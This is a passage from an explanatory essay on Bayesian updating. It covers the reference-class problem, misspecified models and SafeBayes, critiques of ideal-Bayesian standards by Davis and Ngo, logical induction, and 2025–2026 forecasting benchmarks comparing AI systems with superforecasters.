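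Some of the machines' advantage may come from having more time. Guiomar and colleagues' participants made about 950 decisions in a one-hour session, which leaves less than four seconds for each, while the models wrote thousands of words. Huang asked both people and GPT-5 for first impressions, but GPT-5 worked in its normal reasoning mode. None of the 2026 studies taught people a method first, although lessons in natural frequencies can greatly improve scores on word problems. The existing comparisons are a better guide to what people do when they answer quickly than to the limits of human reasoning, which would be better tested by comparing the models with trained people who had pencil, paper and a few minutes.

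Other conditions favour people. Doctors can see a patient's face and ask another question, while the Leeds program had only what a registrar had written down. The button game let people click only on available buttons, but a model could name an unavailable one and waste its turn. Most of the language models in these studies also date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

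For a hospital, it is more useful to compare doctors who have a program with doctors who don't. Adams and colleagues came closest to making this comparison, and their results show why such a trial needs a third group that gets only the form.

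## Would exact updating make a machine's beliefs right?

A machine that applied Bayes' rule exactly could still be badly calibrated and far from the truth, because the rule doesn't supply the prior or the likelihoods. The Leeds program used the same formula in every hospital, yet its accuracy fell from 92% to below 70% when other doctors provided the findings.

### Which women should count?

The 1% base rate in the mammogram problem describes women aged forty who attend screening. The patient also belongs to other groups, such as women whose mothers had breast cancer. With some invented base rates, the same positive result gives very different answers:

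| Group | Base rate | Probability of cancer after a positive mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| No affected relatives | 0.5% | 4% |
| All women aged forty at screening | 1% | 7.8% |
| One affected relative | 2% | 15% |
| Several affected relatives | 5% | 30% |

Philosophers call the choice among such groups the reference-class problem. John Venn discussed it in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach later recommended the narrowest group that has reliable statistics. But narrow groups contain few people. Suppose a hospital has records of 40 women who match the patient in every known respect, and three of them had cancer. That suggests a base rate of 7.5%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.6% to 20%, which would put the posterior between 12% and 68%.

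Statisticians usually fit a model in which age, family history and other traits each raise or lower the risk, so that records from larger groups help estimate the risk in smaller ones. This reduces the problem, but someone still has to choose the traits and decide how they combine. The likelihoods can also depend on the group. For example, mammograms miss more cancers in women with dense breast tissue.

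### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

Enough evidence will usually correct a poor prior, but it can't correct a list of hypotheses that leaves out the truth. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a machine considers only two possibilities, 40% heads and 80% heads, and starts by treating them as equally likely. Exact updating can't lead it to 60%, however many flips it sees, because 60% isn't one of the possibilities it considers.

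Heads is twice as probable under the 80% hypothesis, so each head halves the odds of 40%. Tails is three times as probable under the 40% hypothesis, so each tail triples them. In natural logarithms, a head subtracts 0.693 and a tail adds 1.099. The average change per toss is:

0.6 × (−0.693) + 0.4 × 1.099 = 0.024

After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, the total is 23.6, which means odds of about 17 billion to 1 in favour of 40%. In about one run in five, a few extra heads by chance leave the machine favouring 80% instead, which is also false. In about nine runs out of ten, the machine ends up more than 99% sure of one of these two false values. With 10,000 tosses, it almost always settles on 40%.

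Updating also makes this machine's predictions worse. Before the first toss, it averages 40% and 80% and gives heads a probability of 60%, which happens to be correct. Once updating has put nearly all of its probability on the 40% hypothesis, its average squared error has risen from 0.24 to 0.28. A machine that always predicted 50% would have an error of 0.25.

Bayes' rule gives no warning, because it only compares the listed hypotheses with one another. A separate check would catch the error easily, since 600 heads is about 13 standard deviations more than the 40% hypothesis predicts. The designers could then let the coin's rate of heads be anything from 0% to 100%, and the machine would settle near 60%. Nobody can write such a complete list for why a bridge collapsed. (Solomonoff's predictor includes every program, but no machine can run it.)

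The coin illustrates a general result. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the model is wrong, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the log of an outcome's true probability minus the log of the probability the hypothesis gives it, averaged over outcomes according to their true probabilities. It is 0.081 for the 40% hypothesis and 0.105 for the 80% one, and the difference is the 0.024 per toss. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much more flexible models and derived how fast the posterior concentrates.

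If several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Berk gave an example, and a simpler one is a machine that observes tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, a 40% chance of heads and a 60% chance. Its log odds wander at random, so over a long enough run it will become nearly certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and keep switching.

### Learning more slowly on purpose

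The available hypothesis closest to the truth may be good enough for many purposes, but a Bayesian machine doesn't always find it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted curves to simulated data. Half the points were scattered randomly above and below zero, and the rest lay exactly at the origin. The model wrongly assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. A flat line at zero was the best curve available, and the prior gave it substantial probability. Yet as data accumulated, the posterior moved to more and more complicated curves that predicted badly.

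Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power called the learning rate. This rate is the weight b in the equation that describes people's errors, with the weight on the prior kept at 1. A rate of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and a rate of 0 means no learning. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the rate from the data, roughly by checking how well each rate would have predicted every point from the points before it. In one example it chose about 0.4. SafeBayes predicted far better than standard updating when the model was wrong, and hardly worse when the model was right. So a reasoner whose model may be wrong can sensibly be somewhat conservative. This doesn't justify the conservatism of the people who judged Edwards's chips, because they knew there were only two bags.

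A slower learner needs more evidence to reach the same confidence. Bayes' rule is also not a reliable way to choose the learning rate, because standard Bayesian methods for choosing it didn't slow the learning nearly enough. SafeBayes improved predictions as measured by squared error, but Grünwald and van Ommen consider ordinary updating fine for anyone who cares about the logarithmic score, so the designer has to know what the predictions are for. Grünwald and van Ommen also leave open how often ordinary updating fails in this way with real data.

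A lower rate also cannot add a missing hypothesis. At a rate of 0.4, the coin machine's odds after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses would be about 12,000 to 1 instead of 17 billion to 1, but they would still favour 40%.

### Priests and babies

Ernest Davis argues in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* that the proofs by Cox, de Finetti and others establish much less than people claim. They show that a rational reasoner's beliefs fit some probability model, but not which one. Suppose someone who doesn't know that all Roman Catholic priests are male sees photographs of randomly chosen priests, all of them men. A sensible model starts with a 10% chance that all priests are male and a 10% chance that all are female, and spreads the remaining 80% evenly over the proportions in between. After 11 photographs, this model gives a 60% probability that all 400,000 priests are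 male.

If the photographs instead show 11 babies born in Brazil last year, all of them boys, the sensible model treats each baby's sex as a separate coin toss, so the photographs are no evidence about the sex of the other babies. Both models update on the same evidence by Bayes' rule. But Davis thinks anyone who swapped the models would be far more irrational than the people who committed the conjunction fallacy about Linda.

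A Bayesian can reply that coherence was only ever meant to be a minimum requirement, and that a machine unsure which model to use can give both some probability and update on the evidence. This can still fail in the example of the babies, where the probability of 11 boys is about 1 in 6 under the first model and 1 in 2,048 under the coin-toss model. If the machine starts with the two models equally likely, seeing 11 boys will make it almost certain of the first model, which is wrong, and it will put about a 60% chance on every baby in Brazil having been a boy. To avoid this, it needs a prior that already reflects some biology.

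A sensible person would instead suspect that someone had picked the photographs, a third hypothesis that neither model contains. Davis thought that researchers had done little to explain how people use their knowledge of the world to choose a suitable model. Tenenbaum's proposal to have language models write the probabilistic programs is one attempt to give a machine that ability. But Davis accepts that when someone has a well-grounded probability model, applying the standard rules to it will generally work better than any other way of combining its numbers.

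### Is the ideal reasoner a useful guide?

In *Against strong bayesianism*, Richard Ngo objects to treating an ideal Bayesian as the standard that explains good reasoning in people and machines, though he accepts Bayesian statistics. He compares the ideal to a giant table that lists the best response to every possible input for the next million years. A machine that used this table would act perfectly, but studying it would teach us nothing about thinking. Ngo argues that an ideal Bayesian that simulates every possible universe is just as unlike a reasoner with limited time.

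Ngo also thinks that telling people to imitate an ideal Bayesian is bad advice. An ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis, which a person could never finish doing. It also gains nothing from making predictions in advance, whereas for people, advance predictions help protect against rationalizing afterwards. Advice such as starting from base rates is good, but Ngo thinks people can justify it without any proof about ideal reasoners.

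One reply to his post compares the ideal to the Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine that physics allows. Nobody can build one, but engineers can use it to see how much a real engine wastes. In another reply, an engineer who had worked on a company's spelling checker described recognising its code as a disguised form of Bayes' rule, except that two exponents that should have been equal were different. The engineer looked for the reason and found that some of the test data had also been used in training. Fixing this improved the checker.

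One anecdote is weak evidence, and the fault was an ordinary testing mistake. Still, the engineer knew where to look because of the comparison with Bayes' rule. Such a comparison works when someone can write down the prior and the evidence, as in a spelling checker or a screening clinic. Ngo's objection is stronger for open-ended questions, where nobody can say what the ideal reasoner would believe.

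### Already knowing every consequence

The betting argument for coherence implies that being unsure of a logical truth is a mistake, because a coherent reasoner must already know everything that follows from its beliefs. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. Yet a machine that hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi would do best to assign each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%.

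The mammogram problem involves the same assumption. The three printed numbers already imply 7.8%, so a doctor who says 75% and then changes her answer after working through the arithmetic has learned only what her information implied, and nothing new about the patient. Bayes' rule describes how to respond to evidence, but doesn't cover this kind of learning.

Scientists learn this way as well. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explains the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But they were already certain of the observation, and conditioning on something already certain changes nothing. They learned in 1915 that general relativity implied the observation. Ngo's post raises the same problem as an objection to the Bayesian ideal, since an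 ideal Bayesian never updates on old evidence.

One reply is to treat "the theory implies the observation" as a statement with its own probability, which means giving up full coherence. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues went further with logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It sets the probabilities like market prices, so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The procedure can run on a computer in principle, but it is far too slow to use. Ngo suspects, with less confidence, that his objections also apply to logical induction.

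### Forecasting real events

These arguments don't show how much the problems matter in practice. The closest test is forecasting, where nobody gives the forecaster a prior, a likelihood or a list of hypotheses. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Half of its questions concern data series such as share prices. The others come from prediction markets and similar platforms and more often involve one-off events.

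| Date | Questions and measure | Best AI system | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | All, Brier score (lower is better) | 0.101 | 0.081 |
| April 2026 | Market, Brier Index (higher is better) | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| August 2026 | Market, Brier Index (higher is better) | 76.6 | 75.6 |

The October scores come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the April scores from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, and the August scores from Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026). On the Brier Index, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The superforecasters' score fell between April and August even though they made no new forecasts. It fell because the benchmark rescales scores as its pool of questions changes, so only scores from the same date are comparable.

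In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, the best of them from Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their predictions in a single round in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments between different sets of questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the dispute, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

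The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had won by 20 points, which means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Individual professionals still took the top four places in summer 2026. On current evidence, the best AI systems forecast about as well as expert teams.

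AI progress has been harder to predict. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI then did. One surprise at 5% is compatible with good calibration, but Alexander describes year after year of underestimating AI. Both human and AI forecasters may have based their estimates on past progress when the pace was changing.

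### What a forecasting score measures

A forecast depends on more than updating. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, filters what it finds and combines the answers of several models. Better searching could raise its score even if its updating stayed the same.

Some of the information also comes from other people's judgment. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus compared runs of the institute's own baseline models with and without that number. The models scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the number would have scored 70.9. Of 527 human and AI forecasters, none reliably beat the market price after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

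A forecaster can reach the right probability by making two mistakes that cancel out. Suppose the correct prior for an event is 20% and a news report has a likelihood ratio of 3, so the correct posterior is 43%. A forecaster who starts at 10% and gives the report a likelihood ratio of 6.75 also ends at 43%, and would get the same score as someone who made neither mistake.

Conditional questions come closer to testing the update itself. An example is how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. A Bayesian who later learned only that the Democrats had won should adopt that probability. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year before Alexander wrote, and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026 the experts he spoke to still thought AI was worse at conditional questions than the top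 superforecasters, but would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person.
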